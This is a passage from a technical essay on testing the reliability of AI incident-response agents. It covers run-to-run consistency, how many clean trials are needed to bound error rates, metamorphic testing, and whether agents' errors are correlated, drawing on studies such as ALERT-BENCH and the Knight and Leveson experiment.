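A single deviation lowers the score sharply, from 1 to 0.36. The score also can't reach zero. An agent that decided by tossing a coin would score 0.2 on average, because five tosses can't split evenly and occasionally all agree.

An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1 for consistency. In Eilertsen and colleagues' study, Gemma gave the correct verdict in 81 of 100 runs, which would score (2 × 0.81 − 1)² = 0.38. The version without a log search missed the attack every time and would score 1.

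Outcome consistency was modest for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Small models often scored at least as well as large ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways of approaching a task. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Order can matter in incident response because restoring a computer before collecting evidence from it may destroy the evidence.

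The researchers also made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, for example by returning an error, and changed the names and formats in the data that the tools returned. Most models handled both changes well. This is encouraging for response agents, which must deal with queries that time out and log fields that software updates rename.

Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, and some agents did noticeably worse on them. The size of the drop varied widely between models, although the latest ones generally did somewhat better. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical faults well but remain vulnerable to rephrased instructions.

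This robustness measure may understate the problem. It divides accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. Suppose an agent that decides whether to isolate computers gets 80 of 100 decisions right. After the tasks are reworded, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, so it gets a perfect robustness score, even though the rewording changed 20 decisions.

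Neither benchmark involves security alerts, and the researchers used only one agent design for each. But the tasks resemble a response agent's work because the model must gather information with tools over several steps and then act on it.

### Repeated runs in security work

There is less evidence from security itself. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a test in which an agent investigates simulated incidents with forensic tools. Its main part has 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which address was scanning the network. The researchers set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed for every model.

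Each task was run three times with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check consistency. Scores varied little for most types of task, but GPT-4o's varied more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, particularly on medium and hard tasks. The agents did not always use the same commands for similar questions, and a single wrong command could cause further errors that changed the outcome. Some questions also build on earlier ones, so an agent that fails to extract a malicious file can't answer questions about its contents.

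Three runs are too few to reveal an outcome that occurs once in twenty, and the average can stay steady even when the agent gets different questions right from run to run. The two models are also old. In the main test they failed on 45% and 31% of the questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5 and 18% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The newer models may also be more consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume so.

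In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, Drammeh (2025) makes the much stronger claim that splitting the work among three model calls makes the results deterministic enough for a vendor to guarantee their quality in a contract. The study reports 348 trials, divided equally among three conditions. One was a simulated human baseline with no language model. In another, a single call to a small model, TinyLlama, had to diagnose an incident, recommend actions and assess the risks. The third split these tasks among three successive calls to the same model. The quality score was exactly 0.692 in all 116 three-call trials, while the single-call trials averaged 0.403 with a standard deviation of 0.023.

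All the trials used the same incident, an ordinary outage rather than an attack, in which a login service began to fail after a software update. A program scored each recommendation by looking for version numbers and command names and counting the words shared with the known solution. Different recommendations can therefore get the same score. For example, "rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" matches the solution, but adding "never" in front would not change its marks for specificity and correctness, because the program ignores extra words.

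The constant score was also mediocre, with a correctness component of 0.417 out of 1 in every trial. Drammeh acknowledges that the study used only one scenario and had no human check of the scores, and planned to add more scenarios and human review. Until then, the zero variance reflects a scoring method applied to one incident and provides very little evidence about whether a response agent would repeat its decisions.

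### Repeatability and predictability

An engineer who controls the model, the servers and the temperature can make an agent repeat its decisions exactly. Whether this reduces the agent's errors depends on what causes them.

If each decision in the running example were a single choice of token, the correct token in the EVEN case would always have a probability of 99%. At temperature zero, the agent would always choose that token and make no errors. In the CONCENTRATED case, the agent at temperature zero would always choose the same action for a given error-prone alert type. If the wrong action scored slightly higher for half of those types, the agent would always be wrong on 1% of all alert types and always right on the rest. We will call this the FIXED case.

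| | EVEN | CONCENTRATED | FIXED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong isolation | 1% for every alert type | 50% for 2% of types | 100% for 1% of types |
| Average error rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Wrong isolations if 1,000 organisations face the same alert, of the worst type | 10 | 500 | 1,000 |

When every organisation receives the same bad alert, a more consistent agent leads to a worse outcome. In the FIXED case, the agent behaves like a faulty content update, at least where every organisation's context is the same.

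*GYROval* reports a similar point by Miller about testing, that lowering the temperature may only turn variation between runs into variation between questions. In a true-or-false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. These values result if the model's chance of a correct answer is at first spread evenly between 0 and 1, then becomes either 0 or 1 for each question.

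Rabanser and colleagues still prefer an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks, because engineers can identify the set and debug it or add guardrails. This is a good argument for repeatability. In the FIXED case, a single test on an affected alert type exposes the error, while in the CONCENTRATED case the same test would miss it half the time. But somebody has to think of testing that alert type, so coverage is still a problem.

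Coverage is harder for an agent because its input is text, which can express the same facts in many ways. Qin and colleagues define a deterministic system as one that gives identical scores whenever the configuration, the prompt and the initial state of the sampler are the same, and they note that such a system can still be wrong. Their definition doesn't require identical scores for prompts that differ by even one word. One server may record "286 failed logins" where another records "authentication failure (286 attempts)". A deterministic agent could consistently isolate the first server and close the alert about the second.

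An agent's decision can depend as much on the wording of its instructions as on the wording of a log. When Jajodia and colleagues prepared SIABench, a security professional noticed that many of the original questions gave away part of the answer. For example, asking which address was responsible for the port scan presupposes that a scan took place. The researchers changed that question to whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, which address was responsible. Instructing a response agent to find out how the attacker got in would likewise presuppose that there was a break-in.

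Content rules can be just as sensitive to small changes. A scanner may let a file through if one byte differs from the signature. But an engineer can read the rule and see which byte matters. In CrowdStrike's templates, for example, a change in a wildcard field can't stop the rule from matching if the interpreter works correctly. With a language model, every word of the context enters the calculation, and nobody can tell by reading the prompt which words could change the decision. A tester generally has to run the agent to find out how it will respond to a reworded log line.

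## What a finite test can show about a response agent

A tester who runs a response agent on a few hundred alerts can measure how often it was wrong on those alerts and estimate how often it will be wrong on similar ones, but can't show that any particular future decision will be right. So nobody can fully test an agent's decisions before release. A partial test can still be very useful or barely useful, depending on how many cases it includes and where they came from.

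### The number of clean trials

If an agent makes the wrong decision with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 1% and 100 trials, this chance is about 37%, so 100 trials without an error are weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that an agent with an error rate of p would get through them cleanly only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

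n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is roughly 3/p. The table applies the formula to the running example, in which 1,000 organisations each make 20 isolation decisions a month.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for all 1,000 organisations to make that many decisions | Time for one organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 11 hours | 15 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 to 5 days | 12 years |
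| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 6 weeks | 125 years |

These numbers apply only if the agent makes no errors. A tester who allows for one error needs about 47,400 trials to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

Published tests can be far smaller. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a triage agent that made no mistakes on six synthetic alerts. By the formula, an agent with an error rate of 39% would get all six right one time in twenty. The test gives even weaker evidence about missed attacks, because it included fewer of them. The rule-based system in the same test caught three quarters of the attacks, so four of the six alerts must have been attacks. Catching all four is compatible with missing up to 53% of attacks in general.

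Computing costs don't always explain why tests are small. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDA, a triage agent that cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds per alert. At that rate, 29,956 trials run one at a time would cost about $3,300 and take four and a half days. Other agents are much more expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, or $150,000 to $450,000 for the same number of trials. Whichever agent is tested, someone must also determine the right answer for each alert. At five minutes per alert, that would take an analyst about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work.

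Engineers faced the same problem with software that controls aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates such software needs. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the formula requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would still need 340 years.

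Littlewood and Strigini similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that somebody who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for a certain time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again. After 29,956 error-free decisions, such a person should therefore put the chance of at least one error in the next 29,956 at about 50%.

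Most response decisions don't need aviation targets, because someone can reconnect a laptop that an agent isolated by mistake. For these decisions, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be good enough, and a large vendor could test for it. But an organisation might want the chance of wrongly isolating a hospital's main database server to be below 1 in 10 million. Showing this would take about 30 million trials without an error, which is as many decisions as there are in 125 years of the running example.

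### New scenarios and repeated runs

The formula assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the decisions the agent will face. Running the same alert again does not meet this assumption, because it can reveal only errors that the agent makes on that alert.

The three cases from earlier all have an average error rate of 1%. The CONCENTRATED agent is wrong half the time on 2% of alert types, and the FIXED agent is always wrong on 1% of them. The table gives the chance that a test of 100 runs finds no error.

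| Test | EVEN | CONCENTRATED | FIXED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one run each | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 10 scenarios, ten runs each | 37% | 82% | 90% |
| 1 scenario, 100 runs | 37% | 98% | 99% |

With ten scenarios, the CONCENTRATED agent usually passes because there is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of them is an error-prone type. If one is, ten runs will almost certainly expose it, but only 18% of ten-scenario tests include one.

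If a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each, a CONCENTRATED agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 55% chance of making no errors. A tester who sees no errors therefore can't count the runs as 300 independent trials and claim 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

Repeats are still useful when scenarios are scarce. If a tester has only 100 scenarios, running each five times instead of once lowers the CONCENTRATED agent's chance of passing from 37% to 14%. Further repeats hardly help, because there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 scenarios is error-prone. Repeats make no difference for the FIXED agent.

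Tsegai's test appears to follow this advice, since it used 1,247 different alerts and ran each once. The test replayed four days of recorded activity from a research dataset through a system that stores and searches logs. For each alert, the agent had to search for evidence, then dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. In AIDA, one model call proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides.

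AIDA missed 7 of 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. If the alerts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.5% to 6.3%. But 220 of the alerts came from two detection rules, both triggered by bad requests that the attacker sent to a web server while looking for weaknesses. AIDA caught 217 of these. It missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about an attacker gaining higher privileges. As Tsegai and colleagues note, the last two groups are too small to support a conclusion. The test gives a good estimate of how AIDA handles one kind of web scanning, but very little information about how it handles the later stages of an attack, when a missed alert may matter more.

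The researchers also tried AIDA on a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, so the true rate of missed attacks there could be from about 1% to 24%. This result is less precise than the first, but it adds information about attacks that the first test barely covered.

A test can also show why an agent fails. Tsegai and colleagues compared five simpler agent designs, each of which missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. One design chose each search after seeing the result of the last. It dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, and 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned something. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched in the wrong place. A tester who knows this can write scenarios in which the obvious search finds nothing, and these are likely to reveal more errors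 than the same number of alerts picked at random.

### One success or every success

Two common scores for repeated runs are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent handles a certain alert correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%, while pass^5 is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

The first score suits a tool that writes computer code, because a programmer can generate five versions, test them and keep one that works. A response agent with authority to act carries out its first decision, so no one can compare several attempts and choose the best. If five organisations receive the same alert, pass^5 is the chance that all of their agents handle it correctly.

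An agent's success rate on single runs can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes consistently. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) cites a finding from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, that agents with a 60% success rate on single runs may succeed consistently on only 25% of tasks.

An organisation can also use the reasoning behind pass^k to work out how large a test its goal requires. Suppose its agent makes 240 isolation decisions a year, and it wants a 95% chance of a year without a wrong isolation. The agent's error rate must then be below about 1 in 4,700, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 14,000 trials without an error.

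But pass^k counts one failure in a thousand runs the same as a thousand failures. If 1,000 organisations each face one alert of the same randomly chosen type, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.004% for the EVEN agent, 98% for the CONCENTRATED agent and 99% for the FIXED agent. The EVEN agent scores far worse than the other two, although its typical bad day involves 10 wrong isolations and the FIXED agent's involves 1,000. A tester should therefore also report how often the agent failed on its worst scenario.

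### When the test cases differ from the real work

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the alerts the agent will receive. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what a bank has tested about an agent. The record would state how closely the test setting matched the real one, including the tools, data, permissions and response times, and which situations nobody had tested. Its claims would apply to only one installation, and a new model, tool or set of permissions could invalidate them. The proposal is a working draft, but its reasoning applies equally to security.

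This creates a timing problem for testers who use live decisions as trials. In the running example, collecting enough decisions to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about six weeks. If the vendor changes the model every month, the tester never finishes testing any version. Testing on stored alerts avoids the wait, but the alerts become less representative as the organisation changes its software.

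Attackers also change the mix of alerts on purpose. An average error rate is useful if the mix doesn't depend on the agent's weaknesses. But if an agent's wrong dismissals follow the CONCENTRATED pattern, an attacker who discovers one of the error-prone types can use it every time and get past the agent half the time, even though a sound test put the average error rate at 1%. To guard against this, a tester has to look for the worst cases instead of sampling typical ones.

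Experts may also disagree about the right answer. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage, argues that correct decisions depend on each organisation's priorities, past practice and tolerance for risk, all of which change quickly. After a single suspicious login on a sales laptop, one company may want to isolate the machine, while another may prefer to watch it for an hour. An agent that gives the first company's preferred answer would be wrong at the second, and last year's answers may no longer be right at either.

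Even a few disputed reference answers make very low error rates impossible to measure. If 1 in 1,000 of the reference answers in a test of 29,956 alerts is wrong, a perfect agent will appear to make about 30 errors. Tsegai and colleagues checked their data for a related problem, where log lines were identical apart from the time and a process number but had opposite labels. They found three such cases among the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed all of them. These three of its seven misses may therefore be due to information missing from the log line.

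The agent must not have learned from the test cases either. *REFINE* describes a method that uses a set of alerts to improve an agent's instructions and requires the agent to catch every high-risk alert in that set. This is a sensible safeguard, but a perfect score on that set doesn't count as a series of clean trials, because the method keeps adjusting the instructions until the score is perfect. Tsegai and colleagues avoided this problem by developing AIDA on 170 separate alerts.

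### Stopping a test early

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent may pass a test once and then fail it. For this reason, Bhardwaj runs each test many times and allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". For example, if an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 79% to 96%. A tester who requires at least 85% can't yet pass or fail the agent. If the agent kept succeeding 90% of the time, it would pass after about 200 runs.

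Sequential testing reduces the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%, and accepts a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. A running score starts at zero. Each success subtracts 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8, and each failure adds 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. An agent can therefore pass after 20 straight successes or fail after five straight failures.

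Bhardwaj calculates that a test with a fixed number of runs would need about 109. In Bhardwaj's worked example, a sequential test needs an average of 52 runs for a good agent and 34 for a bad one, but the paper's formulas give about 54 for both, which is still half as many as the fixed test needs.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs from 100 to 22. But every run passed, so there was no drop in the success rate to detect. The tasks were also small. GPT-5.2 used an average of 112 tokens per run, while the agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested used at least about 5,000 per alert. The experiments show only the expected result, that the method stops early when nothing is wrong.

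Sequential testing saves fewer trials when a tester wants to rule out a very low error rate. A tester who passes every agent after n clean trials will pass an agent with an error rate of p at least (1 − p)^n of the time. To keep that chance down to 5%, n must be at least as large as the original formula requires, whatever the stopping rule. So a good agent still needs 29,956 clean trials to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Sequential testing saves trials on bad agents because the tester can stop at the first error, which comes after 100 trials on average for an agent with an error rate of 1%.

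### Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester who doesn't know the right response to an alert may still know that two versions of the alert should get the same response. This is the idea behind metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example of a squaring program, which a tester can check without knowing any squares because a number and its negative should have the same square. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a program that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the classification.

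A tester could change a computer's name from LAPTOP-07 to LAPTOP-12, reorder unrelated log lines or add a message about a printer. If the response agent isolates the computer in one version and closes the alert in the other, at least one decision is wrong. The tester has then found an error without asking an expert which decision is right.

Gupta applied this method to agents that book meetings and flights, handle support tickets and place orders. The test compared the final state of the system, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking, so agents could take different steps to the same result. With the original instructions, agents using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs. After Gupta paraphrased the instructions and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, they succeeded in 141. The 160 runs covered only 20 tasks, and the model is old, so the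 size of the drop is uncertain. But comparing final states would work well for response agents, because a program can easily check whether a computer is isolated or an account is disabled.

The results in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò et al., 2026) are harder to apply. De Zarzà and colleagues rewrote 19 science problems in several ways, for example by reordering the facts or adding background, and gave them to seven models. They counted an answer as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, met this standard 79.6% of the time, and larger models were often less stable. But rewording an answer can lower its similarity score without making it wrong. They also ran each problem again unchanged. Any test of this kind should include these reruns, because otherwise a tester may attribute a difference caused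 by sampling to the rewritten problem.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of rewording. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a stricter measure that counts a task as a success only if the agent succeeds on every version of it, much as pass^k requires success on every repeated run. Under the stricter measure, the agent in the earlier example, which lost 10 of its 80 correct decisions and gained 10 others, would score 70% instead of 80%.

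Metamorphic tests can't catch an agent that is wrong in the same way every time. Gemma, which called every case benign in Eilertsen and colleagues' baseline, might well have passed any test that only required the same answer twice. A tester can add pairs in which the decision should change. For example, adding clear evidence of a stolen password to a harmless alert should make the agent more likely to escalate it. The tester also has to judge which details are irrelevant. A computer's name is usually irrelevant, but a name such as "malware-lab" may explain why the computer has malware on it.

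Because these tests don't need expert answers, an organisation can run them on real alerts, which avoids unrepresentative test cases. The vendor in the running example could send a slightly altered copy of each alert to a second agent that has no power to act, and compare the two decisions. If the alteration leaves the chance of error unchanged and the two decisions are independent, the CONCENTRATED agent's decisions would differ about 200 times a month, always on the same 2% of alert types, so the vendor could soon identify those types. The EVEN agent's decisions would differ about 400 times a month, with no pattern. The FIXED agent's decisions would never differ, although it makes as many errors as the other two.

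## Whether errors that look different are independent

The third premise in the argument for response agents starts from the claim that an agent's errors differ from site to site. Two errors are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the chance of the other. Errors can differ in wording, timing or cause, but only a difference in cause makes them independent.

Suppose an agent isolates a clinic's file server in March and reports possible data theft. In May it isolates a computer at a law firm and reports suspicious use of an administrator account. Both organisations use the same backup program, which copies thousands of files at night using an administrator account, and the agent mistakes the backups for an attack. The errors look unrelated from the reports and their dates, but every organisation that installs the program risks the same error.

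Sampling can hide the connection further. If the agent isolates the computer in only half of its runs, many of the backup program's users will never have a problem, and those who do may attribute it to chance. Which users are affected is random, but with that many users, it is almost certain that at least one will be.

### Two agents and one alert

Software engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works well only if the teams' mistakes are independent. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method dates from 1978, and people have begun to experiment with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

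Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when programs fail independently. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a task and let θ be the share that would fail on a given input. For a response agent, θ can be the chance that one run ends in the wrong decision on a given alert.

If two runs have no influence on each other, the chance that both are wrong about that alert is θ². The average over all alerts is E[θ²], while independent errors would give (E[θ])², the square of the average error rate. The two are related by

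E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ is zero only if every alert is equally likely to cause an error. Otherwise, the probability that two runs are both wrong is higher than the product of their average error rates.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so independent coins would both land tails 25% of the time. These coins both land tails 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%, of the time because the same condition applies to both, even though neither coin affects the other.

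The difference is much larger in the running example, where the CONCENTRATED agent makes all its errors on 2% of alert types and the FIXED agent on 1%.

| | EVEN | CONCENTRATED | FIXED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that two runs are both wrong about the same alert | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a second run is wrong if the first was | 1% | 50% | 100% |
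| Error rate of a majority vote over three runs | 0.03% | 1% | 1% |

Voting helps the EVEN agent a great deal but doesn't help the other two agents. If a single run gets an alert wrong with probability θ, a majority vote of three runs gets it wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. Voting therefore reduces the error rate on alerts where θ is below 0.5 and increases it where θ is above 0.5. For example, if the agent gets an alert wrong 60% of the time, the vote gets it wrong 65% of the time.

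Even when θ is always low, assuming independence can be very misleading. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no input makes more than 10% of programs fail, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When the variation in θ is taken into account, a vote needs 17 programs to fail that rarely.

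Timing affects how visible the overlap is. Suppose all 1,000 organisations in the running example use the CONCENTRATED agent and get one alert a day, which on any given day is the same type for everyone. There are no errors on 98% of days and about 500 on each of the other days. If each organisation instead gets the alert types in its own order, there are about 10 errors every day. The total over 50 days is still about 500, but the daily count is now about the same as the EVEN agent's, so the shared fault looks like unrelated local mistakes.

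The calculation assumes that the same alert types are error-prone at every organisation. Someone who accepts the third premise could reply that each organisation's context is different. If local context gave each organisation its own 2% of error-prone types, unrelated to anyone else's, the errors would be fully independent, and the chance that two organisations would both be wrong about the same alert would be 0.02² × 0.5², or 0.0001. So the premise depends on how much an agent's error-prone alert types differ between organisations, which needs to be tested by experiment.

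### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on this question. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a simple anti-missile program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

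Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. Knight and Leveson's calculation implies that if the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed.

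The mistakes behind these failures show that the same error can look different in different programs. One condition in the specification required the program to check whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program but only 37 in another, because the rest of the code was different. Someone comparing the failure counts might have looked for two separate faults.

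Four programmers made another mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding. This shared misunderstanding caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times. Response agents could fail in the same way. A single misreading of backup activity might cause errors on different alerts in different organisations, depending on what else is in their logs.

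Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults in their study involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody, or that testing catches individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If several vendors improve their agents on the same public set of alerts, the errors that remain may be the same across those agents.

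The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some critics described the work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson tested only the claim that separately written programs fail independently. One clear counterexample shows that nobody can assume this, but it can't show how much failures will overlap elsewhere.

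A vendor could run a similar test on a response agent by giving it the same 1,000 randomly chosen alerts twice. On average, the CONCENTRATED agent would be wrong both times on about five of them, compared with 0.1 for the EVEN agent. The chance that the CONCENTRATED agent would make no double errors is below 1%. But the test gets harder as agents improve. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable programs.

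### One model organised in five ways

The most relevant security experiment is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues used to test AIDA on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The five simpler agents they compared on it all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the same search tools, and differed only in how the researchers organised the model's work. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from the paper's other totals.

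| Agent | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
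| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

The majority vote (Self-Consistency) missed 31 more attacks than the single pass (Direct-Prompt), but voting is not the only difference between the two designs. Self-Consistency used a temperature of 0.7 to make its three runs more varied, while Direct-Prompt used 0.2. Each Self-Consistency run could also make more searches than the single pass and chose them one at a time.

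ReAct is a fairer comparison, since Self-Consistency is three ReAct runs at a higher temperature. The vote missed six more attacks than a single run, a difference too small to mean much. Voting also had little chance of doing better. If each run has a 51.6% chance of missing each attack alert, a vote among three independent runs misses 52.3% of them, or about 118. Voting would have helped on alerts the agent usually gets right and hurt on those it usually gets wrong.

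The five agents' errors overlapped, but far from completely:

| | If errors were independent | Observed | Greatest overlap possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts missed by all five | 9 | 26 | 91 |
| Attack alerts caught by all five | 4 | 32 | 67 |

Some attacks were therefore hard for every agent, and for many others the outcome depended on how the researchers had organised the work. At least one agent escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88%, whereas the best single agent caught 60%. An organisation could run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them did, but its analysts would then also receive 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. The five agents never all escalated the same harmless alert, so in this test wrong escalations varied more between agents than wrong dismissals did.

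This gives some support to the third premise, because it shows that even agents built on one model can make quite different mistakes. But the five agents had different designs. Organisations that buy the same product share its design as well as its model, so they would probably have more errors in common. The agents also all investigated the same simulated network, so the comparison can't show how much the weak spots would differ between customers.

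All five agents tended to dismiss attack alerts when their searches found no records, and 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals followed such investigations. Four agents dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which they found no records, and Direct-Prompt dismissed 80%, compared with 28% when at least one search returned something.

The habit is hard to notice because it usually gives the right answer. Investigations without records also led to 937 correct dismissals of harmless alerts, so an analyst who reviewed a sample of these closed cases would have agreed with about four out of five. Attacks are much rarer in practice than in this test, so an analyst reviewing real cases would agree even more often. The reports would also differ from case to case, since each would describe a different alert and search.

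When the model checked its own work, the check was not independent. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification's corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The two reviews also erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, whereas Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals. The errors look unrelated, but in both designs the model was rereading its own earlier reasoning. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed a decision, it had found no new record.

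### One redesign and many fewer errors

The missed attacks seem to have shared causes, since separate faults would have needed many separate repairs. Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA around the weaknesses they had found. AIDA runs on GPT-4.1, as the five agents do, but it caught 86 of the 91 attacks that Direct-Prompt missed and 23 of the 26 that all five agents missed.

AIDA divides the work into roles. The Strategist chooses what to search for and proposes a verdict, citing its evidence. The Executor, which is ordinary code, runs the searches and records the results in a ledger that no role can overwrite. The Adversary then checks for gaps and contradictions, using the evidence and the proposed verdict but not the Strategist's reasoning. The Judge makes the decision or orders another round of searches. It can close an alert only if there is a harmless explanation or the search was thorough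 enough to justify closing without one.

In one case, the Strategist classified seven email logins in three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary's counterargument was that there had been no failed logins and no connections from outside the company, which would fit an email program reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

The Judge correctly overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time on a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. It never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of an attack, so each of AIDA's seven missed attacks got past all three roles that use a language model. In a second simulated network, the agents missed one more attack because the Strategist had searched too narrowly. The Adversary and the Judge relied on the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the dismissal.

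The better detection of attacks therefore seems to come from the Strategist. In a subset of 300 alerts, 54 came from attacks. The Strategist alone caught 50 of those, as many as the full system did. Its instructions state that a lack of matching records isn't evidence that an alert is harmless, that the alert's details may be the only evidence, and that a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary escalation.

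The researchers changed the instructions, the search process and the division of labour together, so the wording alone may not explain the improvement. Still, one redesign removed most of the missed attacks, which suggests that most of them shared a small number of causes. A vendor that finds such a cause could prevent many errors by fixing it. But one badly chosen instruction could also bring back many of the errors at every customer, and they would appear one alert at a time.

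### Agents built on different models

Organisations could try to avoid shared errors by choosing agents with different models. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on the same 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, in place of GPT-4.1. Each version missed four attacks and raised one false alarm, and the two disagreed on only two alerts, so four of each version's five errors were the same. If the models' errors had been independent within the attack alerts and within the harmless ones, the two versions would have shared about 0.3 errors on average.

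Suppose an organisation ran both versions and had an analyst check only the alerts on which they disagreed. The analyst would check two alerts, find one error by each version, and never see the four errors they shared. Knight and Leveson describe a similar proposal from the 1980s, in which engineers would test safety software by running two versions on many cases and treating the output as correct whenever the versions agreed.

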